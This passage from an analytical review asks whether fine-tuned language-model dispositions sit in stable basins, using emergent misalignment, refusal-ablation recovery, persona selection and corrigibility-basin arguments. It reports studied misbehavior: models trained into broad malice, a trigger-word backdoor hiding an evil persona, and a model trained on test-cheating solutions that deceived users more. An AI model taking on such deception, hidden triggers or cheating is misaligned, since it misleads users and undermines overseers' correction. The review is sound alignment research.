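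The reversal was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misaligned behavior declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while data from the original subject do more to undo the training. They limit their claim to this type of misalignment.

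Their explanation of the spread also fits the shallow view. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, and found that features for toxic and sarcastic characters had become more active. A model may learn such characters in pretraining, so that fine-tuning only has to make them more active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models and traces them to pretraining documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same material did. So the form of the data matters along with its content, as one would expect under the superficial alignment hypothesis.

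### A deep basin at the pretrained distribution

Elasticity implies that models have a basin, though it is often cited as evidence that dispositions have none. A spring has one resting position and pulls back harder the further it is stretched. If models behave this way, they have one deep basin at the pretrained distribution, and an aligned model sits somewhere on its wall. A disposition could also be shallow because there is no basin, as with the level table described earlier.

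Telling a slope from a flat surface requires data that favor neither the disposition nor its opposite. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to using such data in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned aligned models on ordinary instructions and compared examples that called for large changes to the weights with more typical ones.

| Model and examples | KL divergence from the pretrained model | KL divergence from the aligned model |
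|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, large changes | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, typical | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large changes | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, typical | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The more demanding examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But the size of the change an example required correlated with how far that change pointed towards the pretrained weights at only 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the last layer, and not at all in the middle layers. Many of the demanding examples also required very short answers, which aligned models seldom give, so part of the movement may have been the loss of a wordy style.

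OpenAI's result makes it harder to say where the basin is. The retrained GPT-4o returned to the behavior of a well-mannered assistant, which post-training had given it, rather than to that of a pretrained model. Ji and colleagues allow for this, because their larger dataset can stand for either pretraining or the main goal of alignment. This makes their theory consistent with the result, but it also puts the basin wherever the model was before the latest change, so almost any easy reversal would confirm the theory.

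Easy reversal also doesn't rule out a second stable state, because most of these experiments, like OpenAI's, switched between entirely good and entirely bad data. The cubic equation reverses just as easily when r changes that abruptly. If r jumps from 1 to −1, x falls from 1.32 to below −1 in about 2.4 time units, and it recovers equally fast when r jumps back. Both jumps skip the range of r where both stable states exist.

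## The view that trained dispositions sit in basins

The opposite view is that training puts a model in a stable region, so its dispositions survive small disturbances or return after them. The idea entered alignment research before modern chat models existed, in an argument about AI systems that help design their successors.

### A basin made of an AI's own choices

In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) called an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and fix their mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He claimed that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

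His argument starts with an AI agent that builds another one. Most agents would pass on their own preferences. If those preferences are a slightly distorted copy of what the overseer wants, the successor inherits the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent would instead want its successor to share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the rough version improved. Corrigible agents that begin with different errors therefore all move towards the overseer's preferences, and their designers only have to get close enough at the start.

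A simple equation, which is not Christiano's, shows how this would work. Let e be the size of the error in one generation of AI, c the share of it that the next generation corrects, and m the new error that each generation introduces:

e_{n+1} = (1 − c)e_n + m

With c = 0.5 and m = 1, the error settles at m/c = 2 whether it starts at 0 or at 10. With c = 0, it grows by 1 each generation. A large enough error would also destroy corrigibility, setting c to zero, so the basin has an edge.

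The restoring force c comes from the agent's choices and the overseer's responses to them, and time is measured in generations. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, adds nothing to this force. If a developer fine-tunes a corrigible model on harmful advice, the training program fits the weights to that advice regardless of what the model would have chosen. A corrigible model might even be easier to corrupt this way, since it does not resist its developers' changes. Christiano's basin could therefore exist without implying anything about how many bad examples it takes to change a disposition.

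He called the argument a simplification and expected that some small changes to an agent would push it out of the basin. For example, an agent that cooperates with its overseer only because they share the same values could become an adversary if their values differed slightly. He also acknowledged that corrigibility learned from examples can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Jeremy Gillen objects in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that the loop corrects only errors that someone can detect. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they see, but the ship still has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI that has redesigned itself over many research projects also faces conditions that its early tests did not cover. It can report the flaws it notices, but it has to guess about those conditions,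 as its developers do. Training against each observed fault may also hide the fault without removing its cause.

In the equation, this splits the error into a visible part and a hidden part. Suppose tests miss a tenth of each generation's new error, so nobody corrects it. The visible error settles at 1.8, while the hidden error grows by 0.1 per generation and reaches the same size after 18 generations. Gillen accepts that better tests improve the odds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly. He and Christiano disagree largely about the size of the hidden share, which nobody has measured.

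### Asking models whether they want to change

For a model's choices to act as a restoring force, the model should at least favor changes that would make it more aligned. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* describes a test of this on 22 models from five companies. For each of 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "slow", each model rated how much it would want developers to increase or decrease that trait in it, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly want). Five repetitions gave about 1,700 answers per model. The tester, who had scored each trait for alignment by personal judgment, correlated those scores with the answers.

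Every model opposed becoming more deceptive or more harmful, but otherwise they differed widely. The correlation was 0.73 for GPT-5-Mini and 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 0.04 for Grok 4.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Part of the correlation came from the models' preference for positive-sounding words. Correcting for this lowered the correlations of the 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek to between 0.13 and 0.52, and made those of all six Grok models negative. The tester concluded that most companies aim for alignment, but that it is probably not an attractor that models would find by themselves.

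A commenter replied that Grok's developer, xAI, had deliberately trained it away from a friendly attractor. The tester answered that an attractor so easy to escape can't be very strong. Neither point settles the question, because the companies trained their models differently, and even a system with one stable state ends up in different places under different conditions. The differences between the companies' models rule out a pull so strong that it overrides any training, but they don't show whether a given model would return to its earlier behavior after a push.

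The answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do. GPT-4o somewhat opposed becoming more sycophantic, although users widely criticized it for flattery. Grok 4.1 rated "more scheming" both 1 and 5 on different runs. The scoring also counts "obedient" and "docile" as aligned and "autonomous" as misaligned, which many people would dispute. The post proposes a better experiment in which models are fine-tuned towards various traits to see whether those that object to a trait are harder to change. Until someone runs it, the self-reports show only that most models say they prefer alignment.

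### Noise in the weights

Evidence from weights requires no assumptions about what a model wants. Chen and colleagues disturbed all the weights of finished chat models at once. They chose a random direction δ, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution, and replaced the weights θ with θ + αδ, so α is the typical size of the change to a single weight. They then scored the models on general knowledge, math, coding and safety, measuring safety by whether the model gave safe answers to harmful requests.

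Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to α = 0.001, and its scores in math and general knowledge stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. Its coding score fell slowly from 0.88 to 0.74 at α = 0.004, then dropped to 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the range where a score stays flat a basin. The basin was barely visible in a version with 0.5 billion parameters, and nearly twice as wide in the 32-billion version as in the 7-billion one. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, but in Mistral it was much narrower.

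One random direction could be a lucky choice, so they sampled many. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged. They give this result for a noise level of 0.01, but 0.003 seems a safer figure because their appendix describes tests only up to that level, and coding had already failed at 0.006.

Random directions also do the least damage. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction of the same length, every capability vanished at the smallest step they tried. Real fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Moving towards an official update of Qwen2.5-7B had much the same effect as random noise. Training on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, gave a narrower and steeper region. Ten steps of training on harmful requests destroyed safety almost immediately but left the other scores intact.

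Their main theorem connects the width of the basin to the damage that fine-tuning can do. Let p be the model's average score when noise of size σ disturbs its weights. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In their example, p is 0.9 and σ is 0.003. A move of D = 0.003 then guarantees a score of 0.61, and a move of 0.006 guarantees only 0.24. A basin twice as wide allows a move twice as long for the same guarantee.

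These distances are extremely short, because D adds up the changes to all the weights. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model about 250 in total. Fine-tuning that changed every weight by one ten-millionth would move it 0.0084, which would already lower the guarantee to 7%. The bound is this low because it has to hold even for the most damaging direction of change. Chen and colleagues describe it as loose, and it seems of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a particular dataset will damage safety.

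Their experiment on widening the basin is more useful. They pretrained two small models with 127 million parameters, one in the usual way and one with noise added to its weights at each step. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca and measured how much worse they had become at predicting web text. The ordinary model's loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49, and the noise-trained model's rose from 2.97 to 3.37. The model trained to tolerate noise therefore showed about a quarter less forgetting. This tested general language ability in very small models, though, and a disposition such as refusal may behave differently.

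### From tolerance to recovery

A model that keeps its score after a disturbance has tolerated the disturbance. Recovery would require the model to move back toward its state before the disturbance, and Chen and colleagues did not train their disturbed models further to see whether they would.

The flat floor is partly a result of how they scored answers. A model can become less confident in a refusal and still refuse, so a score that counts only right and wrong answers can stay constant while the probabilities change. When they scored by probability, the floor disappeared and the landscape was smooth. Training depends on those probabilities, so it might still pull a disturbed model back even where its score is flat.

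How fast a model would recover depends on how steep the loss landscape is. Suppose the loss rises by ½kd² when the weights move a distance d in some direction. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies d by 1 − ηk. With η = 0.01, half the displacement is gone after seven steps in a steep direction (k = 10), but only after about 6,900 steps in a nearly flat one (k = 0.01). Under continued training on the original data, a model would thus recover fastest in the directions where moving the weights raises the loss most.

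The flat region may not be surrounded by high loss either. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) recounts that early pictures of neural network training suggested isolated basins separated by high barriers, but researchers later found continuous paths of low loss between separately trained networks. Most of that evidence comes from networks that classify images or other inputs. If such paths also connect language models with different dispositions, a model could drift from one disposition to another without its training loss rising. Chen and colleagues also concede that a finished model is not at a true minimum, so further training would move it even if nobody had disturbed it.

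Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, came closer to a recovery test. They edited refusal out of the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then gave the models ordinary further training. They found a direction d in the activations that distinguishes requests the model refuses from ones it answers, and replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − dd⊤W, which removes the part of its output along d. In two of the models, they only weakened that part.

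The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. After 1,024 steps of training on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, the rate was back up to 61%, even though the training had restored only about 0.4% of what the edit removed from the weights. The models were therefore refusing in a different way, as one would expect if many settings of the weights produce the same disposition.

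This recovery may not have been a return to a stable state. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples contain refusals, and Glass and colleagues included such examples on purpose. In a second experiment, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the models on harmful prompts, with low scores for harmful answers but no written refusals. The refusal rate stayed at 7%. They warn against attributing the different result to the training method, because the data and settings also differed. They conclude that recovery followed the pressure in the training data.

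A defender of basins could argue that the edited models were still disposed to refuse, and needed only the few refusals in OpenOrca for the behavior to return. RLHF would then be an unfair test, because a model that hardly ever refuses gives the training hardly any refusals to reward. But the refusals in OpenOrca might instead have taught the models to refuse afresh. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to use the same data to train a model that had never learned to refuse. If that model also reached 61%, the edited models' recovery would reflect only the data.

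### Narrow misalignment turns general

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training favors one disposition over another that fits the same data. After about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to around 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to around 40% of general ones, although it could have fit the data by learning to give only bad medical advice.

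Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the damage. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad. With one bad example to every twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but so did nearly all of the bad medical advice. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + β × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects)

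Training with a large β, which prevents change outside medicine, produced a model that gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. At lower values of β, the rate of misaligned answers to general questions could also be 0%, but broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the trained weights, because the model had learned it too weakly for it to show before.

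They then compared narrow and general solutions in three forms, all applied halfway through a 48-layer model: a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. To measure efficiency, they multiplied the trained weights by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so with smaller weights. To measure stability, they replaced the trained weights x with

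x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, then at ε = 0.6 the new weights keep 80% of the old ones and have the same overall length. At every noise level and in all three forms, the narrow solution's loss rose faster.

Both of these measure tolerance, like the noise tests of Chen and colleagues. The researchers also tested for movement by taking models that had learned the narrow solution, removing the penalty, and continuing to train on bad medical advice. The steering vector and the adapters all moved to the general solution. When they trained a generally misaligned model with the penalty, it eventually became narrowly misaligned.

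| Training objective | Starting from narrow | Starting from general |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | Becomes general | Stays general |
| Bad medical advice with a strong penalty | Stays narrow | Becomes narrow |

This meets more of the ecologists' standard than any other evidence for basins. With the driver fixed at bad medical advice alone, training moves a model from the narrow solution back to the general one, so general misalignment is a stable state of that training. But each row of the table has only one end state, so the experiment gives no sign of alternative stable states. If they exist, they would be at some intermediate β, where a model would keep whichever solution it started with.

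The result also holds only while training on the harmful data continues. This training produces a generally misaligned model, but the model may not stay misaligned if it is then trained on other data. The misaligned GPT-4o model that OpenAI retrained on secure code did not stay misaligned.

One possible reason the general solution is more efficient is that the narrow one has to distinguish medical questions from others, and its loss rises sharply when it gets this wrong. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A general solution that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A narrow solution that gives it 0.6 on 95% of questions, but 0.001 on the 5% it misclassifies as non-medical, has a higher average loss of 0.83, even though its loss is lower on almost every question. However, language models rarely have trouble recognizing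 medical questions, so such mistakes are probably too rare to explain the whole difference.

### Choosing a character

Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution influenced the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. Such text contains plenty of malicious characters but very few who are malicious only about medicine. This fits a broader theory of fine-tuning from Anthropic. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

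On this theory, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user asks for insecure code, the same answer is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. Models trained with these prompts do not become broadly misaligned, which would be hard to explain if the code alone caused the misalignment.

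Several experiments support the idea that the characters exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, extracted from a model early in pretraining, still steer the same traits after post-training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters changed the Assistant's traits, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues admit that their evidence may be skewed, because features that survive from pretraining may also be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

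In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared training on answers written by a model told to be evil with training on merely incorrect advice. The evil answers produced much stronger misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and left their scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged. Incorrect advice lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment. Other groups found broad misalignment after training on wrong advice, but Su and colleagues counted answers as misaligned only if they showed clear intent to harm or support for illegal or unethical acts. The evil answers also display the trait directly, which makes its spread less surprising.

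They call character a stable disposition, but they did not try to train it away. They did show that it can lie dormant. After training on 500 evil answers that followed a trigger word and 500 good answers without it, the models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, much like the GPT-4o model whose misalignment resurfaced under a coding prompt.

Persona selection would not put a model in a basin through evidence alone. Suppose a model starts with even odds between a malicious and a helpful character, and each bad example is twice as likely to come from the malicious one. Twenty bad examples raise the odds of the malicious character to about a million to one. Five good examples of equal weight then lower them to about 33,000 to one, and the model still behaves maliciously nearly all the time. The behavior persists because the odds are still far from even, but nothing pushes them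 back up, and fifteen more good examples would make them even again.

The basin view also assumes that training moves unusual combinations of traits towards familiar characters. This would predict the drift from narrow to general misalignment. It would also explain why some dispositions are more stable than others. A disposition that belongs to a common character is supported by that character's other traits, while one that doesn't fit a common character, such as giving harmful advice only about medicine, needs constant pressure from training to maintain it. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories to the training data about AIs with traits that few fictional characters have, such as comfort with being switched off, so that there is a character to select.

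Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a switch of character. When they rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by deleting a "misalignment direction" from its activations. Deleting the model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but deleting the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. Soligo and colleagues had found that different datasets lead to the same direction, but those datasets were mostly alike in format.

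Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models given a system prompt to be evil. After fine-tuning, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, as in their main experiment, with an average correlation of −0.75 across four models. With the evil prompt the average was −0.08, which they take to show that fine-tuning does not create a generally evil character. But the four evil-prompt correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model the prompt and the fine-tuning gave nearly the same correlation. The experiment does show that any such character comes out more strongly on some questions than on others.

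*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In five models, the rate of a trait on questions like the training data and its rate on other questions often followed a straight line after a probit transformation:

Φ⁻¹(rate on other questions) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on similar questions)

For example, with a = −1 and b = 1, a rate of 50% on similar questions corresponds to 16% on others, and a rate of 84% corresponds to 50%. One underlying strength of character could produce both rates if questions further from the training data have a higher threshold. The slope was also steeper when training could change only early layers.

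Such a line supports a shared cause, but it includes every intermediate strength. If characters were separate basins, few models should be in the middle, and those that are should move out of it when training stops favoring either side. Rao and colleagues could switch their model back and forth and found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, but their data always favored one side or the other. The drift Soligo and colleagues observed also occurred under harmful data, so nobody has yet shown that a partly selected character moves towards a complete one by itself.

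## The view that a sudden change needs no second stable state

One view is that each combination of training data, prompt and steering strength produces a single rate of misaligned answers, and that this rate changes with those conditions. The view doesn't require a state that the model falls back to, although people usually assume one whether they call a disposition shallow or place it in a basin. If the rate changes steeply, a gradual change in conditions looks like a jump in behavior. Ecologists have long raised this objection to inferring two stable states from an abrupt shift.

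### One curve can look both deep and shallow

The usual S-shaped curve is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here p is the share of misaligned answers and z is any quantity that rises evenly with the driver.

| z | p | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points |

As z rises steadily from −4 to 4, p rises from 2% to 98%, and nearly 80% of that change happens between z = −2 and z = 2. When z comes back down, p returns along the same path. This is the earlier one-state curve, tanh(10r), on a different scale.

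The best argument for this view is that a single curve can produce the evidence for both other views. Suppose a push adds 2 to z. A model at z = −4 goes from 2% misaligned to 12%, so its good behavior seems robust. A model at z = −1 goes from 27% to 73%, so its good behavior seems fragile. The two models differ only in their starting points on the curve, so calling one deep and the other shallow would suggest a difference in kind that isn't there.

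### A cutoff in the judge's score

A jump can also come from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about skills such as arithmetic, which seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Researchers had counted a sum as correct only if every token was correct. A model that gets each token right with probability q gets a five-token answer right with probability q⁵. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, q⁵ rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead, the same GPT-3 outputs improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two metrics, both of which score an answer as either 1 or 0.

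The usual cutoff of 30 for misaligned answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and training steadily lowers their average from 50 to 10. The misaligned share then rises from 2% to 98%, mostly in the middle of that decline. The share also depends on the cutoff chosen. At an average of 50, raising the cutoff from 30 to 50 increases the share from 2% to 50%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that published rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They cite Gupta and colleagues, who got substantially different rates when they scored identical outputs with other judges or thresholds.

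This explanation works only if scores pass through the middle of the scale. If nearly every answer is either plainly harmless or plainly harmful, moving the cutoff changes little, and the average score jumps whenever the misaligned share does. Rao and colleagues also point out that alignment has no continuous, calibrated metric, which makes it hard to replace the cutoff with a better measure.

Some jumps in capabilities remain under better metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still started to rise sharply only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into web text. How well the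 model learned the facts changed abruptly with the share of biographies, even when they measured learning by loss.

So scoring cannot explain every jump, but a jump that remains under better scoring may still be a steep curve with one state. Another result in the survey is harder to explain under this view. Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds fell into two groups, and that the split remained under smoother metrics. This resembles the ecologists' random divergence test, and it would be evidence of two states if both groups persisted under continued training.

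### A smooth change inside the model

Behavior can also change sharply as an internal quantity changes gradually. Wang and colleagues tracked the feature for toxic characters in GPT-4o while varying the share of bad examples in the training data. When 5% of the code or health examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only at much higher shares.

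An S-curve would produce this pattern. If z rises from −8 to −5, p rises from 0.03% to 0.7%. Among 400 test answers, the number of misaligned ones would rise on average from 0.1 to 2.7, so an observer could easily miss a large internal change. Wang and colleagues found a similar case in a GPT-4o model they had trained on solutions that cheat on coding tests. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the toxic feature had become more active, and the model deceived users more often in other tests.

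However, the data show only how the feature and the behavior rise. Each mix of good and bad examples produced a separate model, like the tanks held at different nutrient levels, so nobody knows whether the two would follow the same curve back down.

Other researchers think a real transition occurs inside the model. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) calls phase transitions in alignment fine-tuning "by now an established empirical phenomenon". Its evidence includes work by Edward Turner and colleagues, who found that a rank-1 adapter learns its direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. This change is in the weights, so a judge's cutoff could not have caused it.

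Rao and colleagues looked for this transition in Qwen2.5-14B by comparing the adapter's movement over the five steps before each point with its movement over the five steps after. They found a sharp turn near step 200 in the first round of training, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. Later rounds had many irregular turns. Even a reproducible turn would show only that training changed direction quickly, not that the model would resist going back.

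### Too few points on the curve

Testing only a few values of the driver can make a gradual change look like a threshold. On the S-curve, someone who tested only z = −3 and z = 3 would see 5% and 95% and might conclude that the change between them was abrupt.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% correct. They report a "clear threshold" at 50%. But in finance, health and law, the model's performance rose most between 10% and 25% correct and then leveled off. They tested no mixes between those two, so the rise could be a sudden jump somewhere in that range or an even slope. In coding, the mix hardly affected moral alignment. The paper also contradicts itself on whether 10% to 25% incorrect data harms performance much, so it is weak evidence for a threshold anywhere.

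### Prompts and steering as added evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of where such S-curves come from. They treat a model's behavior as reflecting a degree of belief in a concept, such as a particular character. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of that concept, so it adds to their logarithm:

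log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b is the log odds before any examples or steering. N is the number of examples in the prompt that show an assistant answering as the character would, and m is the strength of a steering vector. The constants γ and a scale the effects of the examples and the vector, respectively, and α makes each further example have less effect. Substituting the log odds for z in the S-curve gives the probability that the model answers in character.

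Take b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2, which are invented values. With no examples, a vector of strength 1 raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%. With 16 examples, the same vector raises it from 12% to 50%. A developer who had tested the vector only on short prompts would be badly surprised. The formula also gives the number of examples at which the character becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

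In this case N* is 36 without steering and 16 with it.

Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic or nihilistic characters. They gave it up to 128 examples and varied the steering strength. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Many rising S-curves would do well on that measure, so the correlation of 0.97 for the predicted crossover points is stronger evidence for the formula. The formula also fitted two other small models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It failed for very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards chance.

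The formula has no term for past inputs, so removing the vector or the examples returns the log odds to b. The change is therefore sharp but fully reversible. The derivation also implies that the order of the examples doesn't matter, because it only counts those for and against the character. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, since all their examples favored the character.

Their setup also makes the change almost certain to be reversible. A model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities whenever it gets the same text and the same vector, whatever it processed before. The researchers supplied every example, so the model's own answers never became part of its input. Their results are good evidence that a sharp change can occur without a second stable state, but they can't rule out two stable states when a model's output feeds back into its context or when training changes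 its weights.

### Misalignment as ordinary generalization

Li and colleagues make a similar argument about fine-tuning. They say harmfulness fell with distance from the training data because training carries over most to prompts that the original model represents similarly to that data. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation between harmfulness and distance was only −0.07, so the pattern comes from the training, not the choice of prompts.

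Li and colleagues also checked whether open-ended prompts could explain the decline with distance, since these prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. Open-ended prompts were closer to the medical, financial and sports advice. They were not clearly closer to the insecure code, yet models trained on that code showed the same decline. The correlations somewhat overstate the evidence for the theory. Distance predicts a single prompt's score less well than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that gave the best result.

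In one test, Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions. This barely changed the meaning, but average harmfulness differed by 52 to 74 points between versions, depending on the model. Some of that spread is noise, because each average comes from only 30 answers. A direction they fitted in the original model's activations predicted which versions would get more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, while distance from the training data did not. On the single-curve view, these questions are on the steep part of the curve, where a trivial change to the prompt is enough to shift the model's behavior.

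Fine-tuning does not follow the belief formula, though. When Li and colleagues put eight harmful answers in the prompt instead of training on such answers, harmfulness rose with distance from the training data (average correlation +0.43). A theory that fits prompts and steering vectors may therefore not apply to changes in the weights.

A gradual decline across prompts also does not rule out a basin. A murky lake can be murkier at one end than at the other, and measuring that difference does not show whether the lake would clear if nutrient levels fell. Li and colleagues examined their models after one round of training and did not try to return them to their earlier behavior.

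### A search for other minima

If training can end in any of several valleys of the loss, a different route might lead to a different valley. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps, using different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised it again partway through, which could in principle carry a model out of a narrow valley.

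They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the bad advice better, as measured by training loss, was also better aligned. A large alignment gap within such a pair could mean that the two runs had ended in different valleys. The largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but about 4 points on 200 everyday questions and 1.5 to 2 points on 320 questions about harmful subjects. A gap that shrinks like this as questions are added is mostly noise. On the 320 questions, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that learned the advice better tended to be more misaligned.

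We would expect this if misalignment followed a single curve, but it is weak evidence that no other minima exist. Zhang and colleagues concede that their runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce broad misalignment. They tested the schedules on one model and one dataset, and trained only adapters. All the runs also started from the same model, whereas the ecologists' divergence test starts copies in different states.

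Another limitation is that the measure detects a better-aligned run only if that run also has a lower loss. The narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found for bad medical advice was better aligned but had a higher loss, so this search would have missed it.

### The way up and the way down

Even if sharp curves prove little, defenders of basins can object that a single curve leaves out the model's training history. Huang and colleagues found that models with matching alignment scores relearned at different speeds. The GPT-4o model that behaved well on ordinary questions but not under a coding prompt had kept something from its earlier training. Neither should happen if a model's current rate of misbehavior described it completely. Domingues and colleagues add that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ greatly across eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy.

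These findings rule out the simplest version of the view, in which one number describes the model. But they don't show that a basin exists, because traces of earlier training might fade if the new training went on longer.

Training copies of a model on the same data mix from opposite starting points could distinguish the two views. Suppose a developer trains one copy on good advice and another on bad advice, then trains both on the same half-and-half mix at a constant learning rate until their behavior stops changing. On the single-curve view, both copies should end with the same rate of each kind of misbehavior. If the mix allows two stable states, their rates can stay different indefinitely. Experiments that vary the order of good and bad training data come closest to this test.

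Finding no difference at one mix would not rule out a second stable state, since two states may coexist only in a narrow range of conditions, as in Chase's ponds. In the cubic equation, a sweep that tested only r = −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 would miss the hysteresis.

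## Does the order of fine-tuning matter?

If a disposition has one stable value for each mix of training data, a model's earlier training should eventually stop mattering, but if it has two, that history can decide where the model ends up. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reports such hysteresis in preference training. Rao and colleagues cycled a model between good and bad advice, and Huang and colleagues measured how quickly models relearn what later training has reversed. All three studies appear to show that training history matters. None of them shows that there are two stable states, because history can also matter in a system with only one.

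### Order effects with one stable state

In a toy model with a single weight w, dataset A pulls w towards +1, dataset B pulls it towards −1, and each training step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Starting from 0, a step on A followed by a step on B takes w to 0.1 and then to −0.01. The reverse order ends at +0.01. Both orders use the same data, but the last dataset has slightly more influence. If the steps keep alternating, w settles into a swing between about −0.05 and +0.05, whichever dataset came first.

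Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the general rule for two small steps of plain gradient descent:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Here θ_AB denotes the weights after a step on A and then one on B, η is the learning rate, g is the slope of the loss on a dataset, and H is the curvature of that loss, or how the slope changes as the weights move. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02, which is the difference between the two endpoints.

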